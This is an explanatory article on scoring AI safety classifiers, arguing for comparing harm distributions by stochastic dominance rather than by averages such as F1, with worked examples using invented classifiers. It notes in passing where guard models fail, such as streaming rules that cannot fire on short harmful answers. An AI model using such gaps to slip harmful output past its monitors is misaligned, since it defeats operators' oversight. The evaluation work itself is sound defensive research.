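# Ranking AI safety classifiers by stochastic dominance of harm instead of average harm

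## How safety classifiers are scored, and what a harm distribution adds

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model or rule that labels an AI system's input or output as harmful or harmless, which determines whether the system blocks it. Developers use these classifiers as a second line of defence for chatbots and AI agents, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every jailbreak (a prompt built to get past the refusals). Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *POLY-GUARD* that retraining a large model takes a lot of data, computing power and time, while a small separate classifier can follow a new policy more quickly.

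Safety classifiers are usually compared by an average, such as the share of harmful requests each one misses. Averages are easy to compute and report, but a classifier with a low average can still have a few very severe failures. Comparing the full distributions of harm instead shows how often each classifier lets through harm above any given level. Economists use stochastic dominance to compare risky prospects in this way, and finance has related measures of the worst outcomes. Before applying any of these methods to classifiers, evaluators have to define the harm of a single input and decide what makes a comparison between two classifiers fair.

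### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers compute a score that is higher for inputs more likely to be harmful, then block whatever reaches a threshold. Iris Content Guard, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the company Reflection, returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in its policy. By default, it flags an item when any score reaches 0.5. Other guard models write their verdict as text, but a score can often be calculated from the probabilities they assign to the possible verdicts. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, scored each competing model by dividing the probability it assigned to a "harmful" verdict by the total probability of the possible verdicts.

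The rule can have more than one part. HaloGuard 2.0 computes a probability of harm after every token (a word or piece of a word) while the chatbot is still writing its answer. It halts the answer when the probability reaches 0.975 on one token or 0.70 on two tokens in a row. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) chose this combination in *HaloGuard 2.0* because a single threshold fires on isolated spikes, while a rule that requires a long run of high scores can never fire on a very short harmful answer.

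An operator can also use one score to trigger several actions. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives the example of a product that blocks an input when its score reaches a level that only 0.1% of harmless inputs reach, raises an alert at the 1% level and escalates at the 10% level. In any setup, a higher threshold blocks fewer harmless inputs but lets more harmful ones through.

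### Miss rate, F1 and attack success rate

Testers run a classifier on items that people or other models have already labelled, and count. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through; recall is the remainder, the share it catches. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. (Most papers write "false negative rate" and "false positive rate".) Precision is the share of blocked items that really were harmful. F1 merges precision and recall into their harmonic mean, which in counts comes to

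F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms).

F1 gives misses and false alarms the same weight, whatever their consequences, and ignores harmless items that passed correctly. It therefore changes with the share of harmful items in the test set. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested BERT, a small language model, on emails of which about half were phishing or spam. BERT had a recall of 99.6%, a false alarm rate of 0.8% and a precision of 99.2%. When they cut the harmful share to 2%, closer to a real inbox, the same classifier's precision at the same threshold fell to 70.7%, which lowers F1 from 0.994 to about 0.83.

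Attack success rate comes from red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It is the share of attacks that a human or model judge rates as having drawn out the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this share as an estimate of a probability that is defined only for a stated distribution of harmful prompts, criterion of success and set of attack conditions. Comparing two rates makes sense when the underlying probabilities are comparable and each rate validly measures its own. A rate from one try per prompt is therefore not comparable with a rate from the best of many tries. A miss rate needs a stated population for the same reason, though few results tables include much detail about it.

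Averages of this kind are still standard. Kang and colleagues scored 19 guard models by recall, false alarm rate and F1, and noted that this choice follows the literature. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 guard models by F1. HaloGuard 2.0's headline result is an average F1 of 83.6 over six benchmarks. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 22% gain in average F1 as the headline result for its agent guardrail.

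Some authors add a second measure. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, report calibration error, the gap between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. They include it because operators use guard models to block, pass or defer cases according to that confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) pairs F1 with the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages over all possible thresholds. *Omni-UBench* (2026) combines scores for safety, utility and reliability into one number, their geometric mean.

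All of these metrics count every miss equally. Lenin and colleagues describe how such counting can hide a defect in decision rules that require a long run of high scores. These rules do well on benchmarks whose harmful answers are long, but they cannot fire on short ones. Aggregate F1 does not reveal the defect, because short harmful answers are rare in most test sets and a rare kind of failure barely changes an average, however severe it is. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 has a mild form of this defect, since it fires only after three high-scoring tokens in a row.

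### The loss of a single input

The alternative starts with a harm score for each input, called its loss, which measures the harm the input causes after the classifier has acted. If the classifier blocks the exchange, the loss is 0. Otherwise, the loss is the severity of the AI system's response, which may still be 0 because the model may refuse or give an answer that is useless to anyone with bad intentions.

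A miss thus does not necessarily lead to harm. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that act in a physical or simulated environment, measures the two separately. Its bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes, and its hazard success rate is the share in which the harmful end state occurs. The hazard success rate is closer to what a loss measures.

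Losses differ from input to input partly because harms differ in severity. Ovalle and colleagues let each model flag at most 5% of harmless requests and then counted how many harmful ones it caught. Iris Content Guard caught 78.6%, and the next best model caught 66.1%. On chemical weapons, though, Iris caught 61.1% and the best competitors caught 65.6%. That gap is only seven requests out of 157, so it may be due to chance. But the overall rate would not show even a large gap, because it counts a missed request about nerve agents the same as a missed request for sexual content. A graded loss gives them different weights, and some moderation datasets now include the severity grades needed to do this.

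The other source of variation is random sampling, which can lead a language model to refuse a harmful prompt one time and give instructions the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts did not get the same outcome (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample agreed with the combined verdict of all the samples 92.5% of the time.

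Some of this is noise from the judge, since two judge models agreed on only 89.1% of the answers that both had labelled. The instability also varied widely by type of harm. In the closer study of the Llama model, 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Chance may therefore matter less for grave harms than the totals suggest, at least in small models given requests without a jailbreak.

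Because of this randomness, we can reasonably define an input's loss as either the severity of one sampled answer or the average severity of many. The two definitions give the same expected mean over all inputs but different distributions of loss.

Suppose the classifier lets through 100 harmful inputs, and a severe answer scores 100 while a harmless one scores 0. In the first case, every input has a 1% chance of drawing a severe answer. In the second, one input always draws a severe answer and the other 99 never do. The mean loss is 1 in both cases. Averaging the loss over each input's possible answers gives 100 losses of 1 in the first case, and one loss of 100 and 99 losses of 0 in the second. With only one sampled answer per input, the expected share of severe losses is 1% in both cases, so they look alike.

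Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the chance of success for each of 100 malicious prompts. As they raised the temperature, the average stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the chances varied far more from prompt to prompt.

Which definition is better depends on the use. If each user sends a prompt once, the single sampled answer determines the actual harm. If an attacker can search for a prompt that works every time and then reuse it, the per-input average is more informative. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes this second view and ties the risk of a deployment to the upper tail of the per-query probabilities, because a service with a million queries must account for the one-in-a-million query.

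### The distribution of harm

The harm distribution is the distribution of the loss over a stated population of harmful inputs. Let L be the loss of an input drawn at random from that population. There are three equivalent ways to describe the distribution of L.

The distribution function F(t) = P(L ≤ t) gives the share of inputs whose loss is at most t. The exceedance curve P(L > t) = 1 − F(t) gives the share whose loss is above t. The quantile at level p is the smallest t for which at least a share p of the inputs have a loss of at most t. People in finance call it value at risk.

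The losses can be drawn as a row of posts, one for each harmful input, arranged from left to right in order of loss, with each post's height equal to its loss. With a good classifier, nearly all the posts have almost no height, but they begin to rise towards the right-hand end, and the last few may be very tall. The quantile at level p is the height of the post a fraction p of the way along the row. The exceedance at t is the share of posts taller than t.

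The familiar numbers are all features of this picture. The exceedance at t = 0 is the share of inputs that caused any harm, which equals the miss rate if every miss causes some. The mean harm is the average height of the posts, and for losses that are never negative it also equals the area under the exceedance curve:

mean harm = ∫ P(L > t) dt, taken from t = 0 upwards.

If every miss counts as 1, the curve has a single step, and mean harm equals the miss rate. When losses are graded by severity, the two can differ, and very different curves can have the same area under them, and so the same mean harm. Frequent small harms produce a curve that starts high and soon drops to zero, while rare disasters produce one that starts low and extends far to the right.

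To average harm across grades, somebody has to decide how many minor harms equal one severe harm, and the mean changes depending on whether they choose 30, 100 or 1,000. The share of inputs that cause severe harm does not depend on that choice, because it requires only an agreed order of the grades.

### Why false alarm rates have to match

A classifier that blocks everything is useless, but its loss is 0 on every input, so no other classifier can have a better harm distribution. Lowering a classifier's threshold has a smaller effect of the same kind. The classifier still blocks every input it blocked before, plus some new ones, so the loss on each input falls or stays the same. Every sensible summary of harm, whether the mean, a quantile or the whole distribution, then improves or stays the same, even though the classifier is no better at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. Comparing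 harm is therefore meaningful only if both classifiers block the same share of harmless inputs.

Guard models at their default settings are far from meeting that condition. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports results for four of them on the same items. Llama Guard 3 had a false alarm rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 34.5%; WildGuard, 13.1% and 10.9%; ShieldGemma, 3.8% and 50.2%; and Aegis, 18.7% and 16.7%. WildGuard does better than Aegis on both measures. The results don't show whether WildGuard is better than Llama Guard 3, because they don't include Llama Guard 3's miss rate at a 13.1% false alarm rate. The balance between false alarms and misses can also vary for the same model. Wu and colleagues found the ShieldGemma models far more prone to false alarms than to misses, the reverse of the *Safety-Flag* result. Different harmless items or a different way of prompting the model could produce such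 a reversal.

Ovalle and colleagues show how much matching can matter. They first compared models by F1 at the default decision, where the models flagged anything from 4.8% to 29.3% of harmless requests. Then they gave each model the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of them, and repeated the exercise with a limit of 10%. Their figures for requests include these:

| Model | F1 at default | Harmless requests flagged at default | Harmful requests caught, 5% limit | Harmful requests caught, 10% limit |
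|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

DeepSeek's model is 12 points ahead of GPT-OSS-Safeguard on F1 but almost 20 points behind it when false alarms are limited to 5%. Models that reason before they answer tend to give verdict probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Lowering the DeepSeek model's false alarm rate from 8.6% to 5% therefore means placing the threshold among the many scores near 1, which also removes a large share of its correct detections. GPT-OSS-Safeguard was already under the limit, so it didn't have to lose any correct detections to meet it.

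Iris Content Guard and the benchmark are both Reflection's, so the model's lead calls for some caution, but the reversal between the two outside models does not depend on that. At the 10% limit, DeepSeek's model is ahead again. Matching false alarm rates makes a comparison fair only at the matched rate, which has to be based on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

### Setting the threshold from harmless inputs

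Matching classifiers' false alarm rates requires no harmful examples, because the false alarm rate at a threshold is the share of harmless inputs that score at or above it. To hold the rate at 1%, one can score a large sample of harmless inputs and set the threshold at the 99% quantile of their scores. With 10,000 harmless inputs and no ties, that is the hundredth-highest score.

Berlin favours this approach for security products because attacks change quickly, while harmless traffic stays comparatively stable and is easy to collect in bulk. Detection quality is then assessed separately, by comparing candidate models at the same false alarm rate. According to Berlin, measuring a false alarm rate p to within a relative error r takes about 4/(r²p) harmless inputs. For a rate of 1%, that means 1,600 inputs for a relative error of 50%, and 40,000 for a relative error of 10%.

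Conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranks, turns the same idea into a guarantee. For each new input, Bista and colleagues count how many of n harmless calibration inputs score at least as high, add one, and divide by n + 1. They block the input if the result is at most α, the target rate. If the new input is itself harmless and exchangeable with the calibration set (roughly, drawn in the same way), its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance of blocking it is at most α. With their 2,000 calibration emails and a target of 1%, the classifier blocks an email only if at most 19 harmless ones score at least as high.

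The guarantee covers only false alarms, and recall can drop sharply when the scores take few distinct values. Claude Sonnet 4, asked for a probability of phishing, used only 11. A threshold tuned the usual way for 1% false alarms produced 4.0% on the test emails. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, which used ten values, the conformal threshold gave 0.1% false alarms and 56.4% recall. When Bista and colleagues instead averaged three random samples of GPT-4o's score, they got 105 distinct values, and recall at the conformal threshold was 73.2%.

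These are emails rather than chatbot prompts, but tied scores cause the same problem anywhere. Under a shared limit of "at most 1%", BERT ended up at 0.6%, Claude at 0.8% and GPT-4o at 0.1%, so the classifiers were not really matched. Breaking ties at random would close the gap, but a classifier might then block an email one day and pass an identical one the next.

Guards that return only a verdict are harder to compare. Kang and colleagues avoided threshold-free measures partly because commercial services such as Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail don't return a score. One can still compare such a service with a guard that has an adjustable threshold by setting that threshold to match the service's false alarm rate. Two verdict-only services with different rates can't be matched this way because neither has a threshold to adjust.

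The match also holds only for the harmless inputs it was measured on. HaloGuard 2.0 uses the same decision rule on every benchmark, yet its false alarm rate ranges from 0% to 27.0%. Lenin and colleagues declined to tune thresholds for each benchmark because the distribution a request comes from is unknown in deployment. They found that such tuning inflates average F1 by about three points. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose the threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

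Some published comparisons do hold the rate fixed. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two competing systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, before people tried to break them. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. These percentages include any harmful requests, but they approximate a false alarm rate as long as such requests are rare. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports recall at false alarm rates of 1% and 5% for prompts about finance, medicine and law. One version of the Aegis guard caught 43.5% of the harmful prompts at 1% and 75.4% at 5%.

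### Three invented classifiers

The later comparisons use a small example with three invented classifiers, A, B and C, and invented numbers. Each classifier's threshold is the 99% quantile of its own scores on the same harmless inputs, so each has a false alarm rate of 1%. All three screen the same population of harmful inputs. Each input that gets through receives one sampled answer, and the loss is 1 for a minor harm, 10 for a serious one and 100 for a severe one. Inputs not in the table have a loss of 0.

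| Classifier | Minor harm (loss 1) | Serious harm (loss 10) | Severe harm (loss 100) | Miss rate | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0% | 0.4% | 0 | 6.4% | 0.100 |
| B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 1.34% | 0.080 |
| C | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 1.12% | 0.049 |

In the example every miss causes some harm, so the miss rate is the sum of the three shares. The mean harm weights each share by its loss, which for A gives 0.060 × 1 + 0.004 × 10 = 0.100. The area under the exceedance curve also equals the mean harm. A's curve is at 6.4% from t = 0 up to 1, at 0.4% from 1 up to 10, and at zero from there on, so the area is 0.064 × 1 + 0.004 × 9 = 0.100. A's 95% quantile is 1, because 93.6% of the inputs cause no harm and 99.6% cause at most minor harm. Its 99.9% quantile is 10.

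The miss rates are much lower than those Ovalle and colleagues measured for real guard models, even at their looser limit of 5%. Low rates suit a comparison of A, B and C because the interesting differences between them lie in a few inputs per ten thousand.

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, the F1 scores would be 96.2% for A, 98.8% for B and 98.9% for C. C ranks first and A last on miss rate, mean harm and F1. In a million harmful inputs, B lets through 400 severe harms, C lets through 200, and A lets through none.

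## Stochastic dominance: less harm at every level of severity

A lets no severe harm through, so whether it should rank last depends on how much worse a severe harm is than a minor one. Reasonable people give very different answers to that question. Stochastic dominance identifies the pairs of classifiers that rank in the same order whatever the answer.

### First-order dominance

Take two classifiers, X and Y, with matched false alarm rates, and let L_X and L_Y be their losses on inputs from the same harmful population. X has first-order dominance over Y if

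P(L_X > t) ≤ P(L_Y > t) for every threshold t.

Whatever level of harm we pick, X is no more likely than Y to let through something worse. The dominance is strict if X is less likely to do so at one threshold or more. (Without that addition, two classifiers with identical harm distributions dominate each other.)

The exceedance curves of A, B and C step down only at losses of 1, 10 and 100, so three shares per classifier are enough to compare them at every threshold:

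| Classifier | Any harm (loss above 0) | Serious or severe harm (loss above 1) | Severe harm (loss above 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.40% | 0.40% | 0 |
| B | 1.34% | 0.34% | 0.04% |
| C | 1.12% | 0.22% | 0.02% |

C has a lower share than B in every column, so C dominates B. A has a higher share than B in the first two columns and a lower share in the last. The curves for A and B cross at a loss of 10, with A's higher below that point and B's higher from there up to 100, so neither dominates the other. There is also no dominance between A and C. First-order dominance therefore ranks one of the three pairs.

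A classifier does not dominate another if it does worse at even one severity threshold, however small the gap, so some evaluators prefer near-dominance scores such as the violation ratio. Gaps as small as 0.02% can also be due to chance, so on real data a claim of dominance needs a statistical test.

### Two equivalent forms

Equivalently, X dominates Y exactly when X's quantile is no higher than Y's at every level p. If we sort each row of posts by height and put X's row in front of Y's, X dominates Y when no post in the front row is taller than the one directly behind it. C dominates B because C's posts are never taller than B's at the same position. C's row starts to rise 98.88% of the way along, and B's starts at 98.66%. C's posts reach a height of 10 at 99.78% and 100 at 99.98%, while B's reach those heights at 99.66% and 99.96%.

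The condition can also be stated in terms of how people weight harms. Let w(t) be the weight someone gives to a loss of t, where w is any function that never decreases as t increases. One person may count a severe harm as 20 minor ones, and another may count it as a million. X dominates Y exactly when the average of w(L_X) is no higher than the average of w(L_Y) for every such w. So if X dominates Y, everyone who ranks the harms in the same order will agree that X does at least as well, even if they weight the harms differently.

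The three forms are equivalent because each implies the next, in a circle:

- **From exceedances to quantiles.** If X's exceedance curve is never above Y's, then X's distribution function is never below Y's. It has therefore reached p by the time Y's does, so X's quantile at level p is no higher.
- **From quantiles to weightings.** Pick a level p at random between 0 and 1 and read off the quantiles of both classifiers. This amounts to picking a random position along the row of posts, so the two heights have the same distributions as L_X and L_Y. X's height is no greater at any position, and w never falls, so X's weighted height is no greater either. Averaging over all positions preserves that.
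- **From weightings to exceedances.** Choose the w that is 0 for losses up to t and 1 for losses above t. The average of w(L) is then P(L > t). Because the weighting condition holds for every w, it holds for this one, whatever t is.

The second step pairs the losses of X and Y by rank, not by input. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) describes this pairing as a kind of canonical joint representation of the two distributions. If X dominates Y, their losses can always be paired so that X is never worse, a result that Strassen's theorem generalizes. But X can still do worse than Y on many individual inputs.

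### Origins, and a change of sign

Economists developed these rules to compare investments and other uncertain prospects, because they rarely know exactly how much a person values each outcome. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* dates the idea's earliest uses to 1932 and its systematic development to 1969 and 1970. The standard references are *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (Hadar and Russell, 1969), a paper by Hanoch and Levy from the same year, and *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970).

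This literature treats larger outcomes as better, and several AI papers follow the same convention. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) scores each answer of a language model so that higher is better, and defines X as dominating Y if X's distribution function is nowhere above Y's. For losses, X dominates Y if X's distribution function is nowhere below Y's. Software written for gains will therefore rank the more harmful classifier first if it is given raw losses. Multiplying every loss by −1 before the calculation prevents this. Reversing the software's ranking afterward also works for first-order dominance, but it gives wrong answers for second-order dominance.

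### Dominance cannot reverse a ranking by mean harm

Mean harm is the area under the exceedance curve. If X dominates Y, X's curve is nowhere above Y's, so X's mean harm is no higher than Y's. If X's curve is lower over some interval, X's mean harm is strictly lower, so the two means can be equal only if X and Y have the same harm distribution.

So dominance never ranks X ahead of Y when Y has the lower mean harm. If an evaluator thinks A is better than B because A never lets through a severe harm, dominance won't support that ranking and will leave the pair unranked. A lower mean harm doesn't guarantee dominance either, since B has a lower mean harm than A but doesn't dominate it.

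Dominance shows which parts of a ranking by mean harm stay the same under other severity weights. C ranks ahead of B whatever losses we assign to the three grades, as long as more severe grades get larger losses, but B ranks ahead of A only for some choices of those losses.

### When harm is recorded as yes or no

If a benchmark records each miss as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, a classifier with miss rate m has P(L > t) = m for 0 ≤ t < 1 and P(L > t) = 0 for t ≥ 1. Of two classifiers, the one with the lower miss rate has the lower curve and dominates the other, so dominance ranks every pair in the same order as the miss rate.

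Second-order dominance also gives the same ranking as the miss rate here. If the miss rate is m, the average loss over the worst share s of inputs is m/s when s is larger than m, and 1 otherwise. A lower miss rate therefore reduces this average or leaves it unchanged at every s.

Most of the benchmarks behind published F1 scores label items only as harmful or harmless. On such data, ranking by stochastic dominance is the same as ranking by miss rate. To learn more than the miss rate, evaluators need severity grades or several sampled answers per input. If they record the share of each input's sampled answers that cause harm, the loss can take values between 0 and 1, and the curves can cross again. In the earlier example of 100 inputs, more inputs have a chance of harm above 0.5% when the risk is evenly spread, but more have a chance above 50% when it is concentrated, so neither case dominates.

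### Severity as an order or as an amount

An ordinal scale only ranks values, while a cardinal scale also gives meaningful differences between them. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, note that automatic metrics are typically cardinal and human ratings generally ordinal. A rater who calls one text "good" and another "fair" ranks them without saying how far apart they are. Averaging requires those distances, so Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, object to averaging ordinal criteria. Severity grades such as "minor", "serious" and "severe" are ordinal unless somebody has justified the numbers attached to them.

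First-order dominance depends only on how losses rank by severity. Suppose we replace every loss L with g(L), where g is any strictly increasing function. Then g(L) exceeds g(t) exactly when L exceeds t, so the exceedance share at threshold t before the change equals the share at g(t) after it. The change therefore doesn't affect whether one classifier dominates another or their curves cross.

Mean harm has no such protection. We can keep minor harm at 1 and serious harm at 10, and vary only the loss for severe harm:

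| Loss for severe harm | Mean harm of A | Mean harm of B | Mean harm of C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.049 | C, B, A |
| 200 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.069 | C, A, B |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.440 | 0.229 | A, C, B |

By mean harm, A ranks above B when a severe harm counts as more than 150 minor ones, and above C when it counts as more than 355. C ranks above B at every weight because it dominates B. If nobody can justify giving a severe harm a loss of 100 rather than 400, the only part of the mean ranking worth reporting is that C is better than B.

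This protection covers relabelling the grades of harm but not merging them. Suppose a benchmark has only two grades, "minor" and "serious or worse". A's shares are then 6.4% for any harm and 0.4% for the upper grade, while B's are 1.34% and 0.34%. B now dominates A, because the severe harms that B lets through are counted in a broader grade. Dominance on a fine scale survives merging, but dominance on a coarse scale may disappear when the grades are separated. A yes-or-no record is the extreme case, since it merges all grades of harm and removes every crossing. It is worth checking how much the top grade covers before relying on a claim of dominance.

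First-order dominance also requires evaluators to agree on how to rank harms by severity, which may be hard for harms of different kinds. Few people will dispute that a working synthesis route for a nerve agent is worse than an insult, but it is much less obvious whether detailed fraud advice is worse than harassment of a named person.

### Second-order dominance

First-order dominance allows even a weighting w that gives every harm the same weight, so that a severe harm is no worse than a minor one. We can rank more pairs if we exclude weightings like this. Second-order dominance keeps only those in which each further unit of loss adds at least as much weight as the unit before it. Such weightings are convex, and the resulting order is called the increasing convex order.

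In terms of tail averages, X has second-order dominance over Y if

CVaR of L_X at level p ≤ CVaR of L_Y at level p, for every p from 0 up to 1.

CVaR at level p is the average loss over the worst 1 − p fraction of inputs. We can also compare excess harm, the average amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold t, counting inputs below t as 0. Excess harm equals the area under the exceedance curve to the right of t. X has second-order dominance over Y exactly when X's excess harm is no higher than Y's at every t.

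The posts show why these two conditions agree. In the last share 1 − p of a row, the posts rise above t by CVaR − t on average, counting posts shorter than t as negative. The product (1 − p)(CVaR − t) can't exceed the excess harm above t, because the excess harm includes every post taller than t and no negative amounts. The two are equal if the share begins where the posts reach height t.

Now suppose that X's excess harm is no higher than Y's at any threshold. For a given p, let t be Y's quantile at p. Then

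(1 − p)(CVaR of L_X − t) ≤ excess harm of X ≤ excess harm of Y = (1 − p)(CVaR of L_Y − t),

so X's CVaR is no higher. For the converse, start from a threshold t, let p be the share of X's losses that are at most t, and run the same argument in the other direction.

If X does at least as well on excess harm above every t, it also does at least as well under every convex, non-decreasing weighting of losses from 0 upwards. This is because excess harm above t is the average of a convex, non-decreasing function of the loss, and every such weighting is a constant plus a sum (or the limit of sums) of positive multiples of these functions for different values of t.

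First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, because a condition that holds for all non-decreasing weightings also holds for the convex ones among them. Second-order dominance implies that mean harm is no higher, because CVaR at level 0 is the mean.

Consider two more invented classifiers with the same mean harm. D lets through serious harm (loss 10) on 1% of inputs, and E lets through severe harm (loss 100) on 0.1% of inputs. Both have a mean harm of 0.1. Their exceedance curves cross, because D causes harm more often but never severe harm. The tail averages do not cross:

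| Worst share of inputs | Average loss, D | Average loss, E |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

D second-order dominates E. Anyone who thinks a severe harm is at least ten times as bad as a serious one should prefer D or be indifferent.

Rothschild and Stiglitz studied pairs with equal means, like this one. They considered four plausible meanings of "Y is riskier than X": Y has the distribution of X plus noise, every risk-averse person prefers X, Y has more weight in its tails, or Y has a higher variance. They proved that the first three define the same order and that variance defines a different one. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected an error in one construction in the proof and showed that the conclusions stand. Replacing each of D's serious harms with a lottery that gives a severe harm one time in ten and no harm otherwise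 turns D into E. The lottery's average loss is still 10, so E's losses are D's losses plus noise.

Variance can mislead even when the means are equal. A classifier that lets through minor harm on 9.5% of inputs and severe harm on 0.005% would have a mean harm of 0.1, the same as D, and a variance of 0.585, compared with 0.99 for D. Its lower variance makes it look safer, but it would let through 50 severe harms per million harmful inputs, while D lets through none.

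D and E also show why it is a mistake to run software that tests second-order dominance for gains on raw losses and then reverse the result. When distributions of gains have equal means, risk-averse people prefer the less spread-out one, so the software would rank D first. Reversing that ranking would wrongly make E the safer classifier.

Neither A nor B has second-order dominance over the other. A can't dominate B because B has the lower mean harm, and B can't dominate A because on the worst 0.04% of inputs, B's average loss is 100 and A's is 10. If the loss for severe harm is 200 instead of 100, A has second-order dominance over B, since A's average loss over the worst inputs is then no higher than B's, whatever share of inputs is counted. The result changes at 150, where the means are equal. Unlike first-order dominance, second-order dominance depends on the distances between grades, so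 an evaluator who uses it has to defend those distances.

In return, tail averages can rank more pairs than quantiles can. When Nitsure and colleagues compared language models on a combination of eight automatic metrics, the quantile curves gave no clear order, but the tail averages separated the models more clearly.

### Several criteria at once

All these comparisons assume matched false alarm rates, but operators can't match the rates of two services that return only verdicts. If they instead rank the services by a weighted sum of missed harm and false alarms, the ranking depends on the weights. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for comparing classifiers on several criteria without choosing weights.

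Their unit of comparison is a data set, and each classifier receives one value per criterion on each data set. For safety classifiers, the criteria could be the worst grade of harm that gets through on a test set, which is ordinal, and the false alarm rate, which is cardinal if every false alarm costs about the same. The method then has four steps, given here in the version of Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*:

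1. Order the outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another if it is at least as good on both criteria. "Minor harm, 2% false alarms" beats "serious harm, 3% false alarms", but "minor harm, 3%" and "serious harm, 2%" have no order.
2. Order the improvements. One improvement is at least as large as another if it lowers the false alarm rate by at least as much and its change in harm grade spans the other's. Going from "severe, 5%" to "none, 2%" is a larger improvement than going from "serious, 4%" to "minor, 2%".
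3. Collect every utility function (a function that gives each outcome a number, higher for better) that agrees with both orders.
4. Compare the averages. X dominates Y if X's average utility over the data sets is at least as high as Y's for every utility function in the collection.

If step 2 is empty because no criterion has meaningful differences, the method is first-order dominance for outcomes that may be only partly ordered. Evaluators who can't agree whether fraud advice is worse than harassment can use it by leaving the two unordered. If the two orders instead fix the utility function up to its zero point and unit, the method reduces to comparing each classifier's average utility.

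A small example shows what the cardinal information adds. Suppose that F and G each let through nothing worse than minor harm on two equally important test sets. F has false alarm rates of 1% and 4%, and G has 3% on both. F has both the lowest and the highest rate, so first-order dominance does not rank them. But the harm grades are all the same, and equal differences in the false alarm rate count equally, so only the average rate matters. F's average is 2.5% and G's is 3%, so F has higher expected utility under every utility function in the collection and therefore has generalized stochastic dominance over G.

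There are usually too many compatible utility functions to list, but a computer can search them with a linear program, a type of optimization problem. The program treats the utility of each outcome as an unknown between 0 and 1 and finds the compatible values least favourable to X. If X's average utility is still at least as high as Y's, X dominates Y.

We can do this by hand for the three invented classifiers, with harm grade as the only criterion and inputs in place of data sets. Let no harm have utility 1, severe harm 0, minor harm u, and serious harm v, with u ≥ v. In percentage points, C's average utility minus B's is

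0.22 − 0.10u − 0.10v.

The lowest possible value is 0.02, at u = v = 1, so C dominates B. B's average minus A's is 5.06 − 5.00u − 0.10v, which falls to −0.04 at u = v = 1. B therefore doesn't dominate A, because it does worse than A if only severe harm matters. A does worst against B at u = v = 0, where every harm is equally bad and its average is 5.06 points lower. For a pair that crosses, evaluators can use these extremes to see what someone would have to believe to prefer either classifier.

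Generalized dominance still leaves a trade-off between missed harm and false alarms because its collection of utility functions includes some that give almost no weight to one of the criteria. X therefore dominates Y only if it has first-order dominance on harm grade alone and its average false alarm rate is no higher than Y's. On the *Safety-Flag* results, for example, WildGuard dominates Aegis, but WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma remain unranked against one another. Matching false alarm rates is still better wherever an operator can do it.

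Jansen and colleagues define the GSD-front as the set of classifiers that no competitor strictly dominates. They proved that it is never larger than the Pareto front, which excludes a classifier only if some competitor beats it data set by data set. They compared seven general-purpose classifiers on 80 data sets by accuracy, training time and prediction time, and treated the times as ordinal because they depend on the computer. All seven were on the Pareto front, but only random forests, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours were on the GSD-front. With plain first-order dominance, which ignores the size of differences in accuracy, they found no significant ranking at the 5% level.

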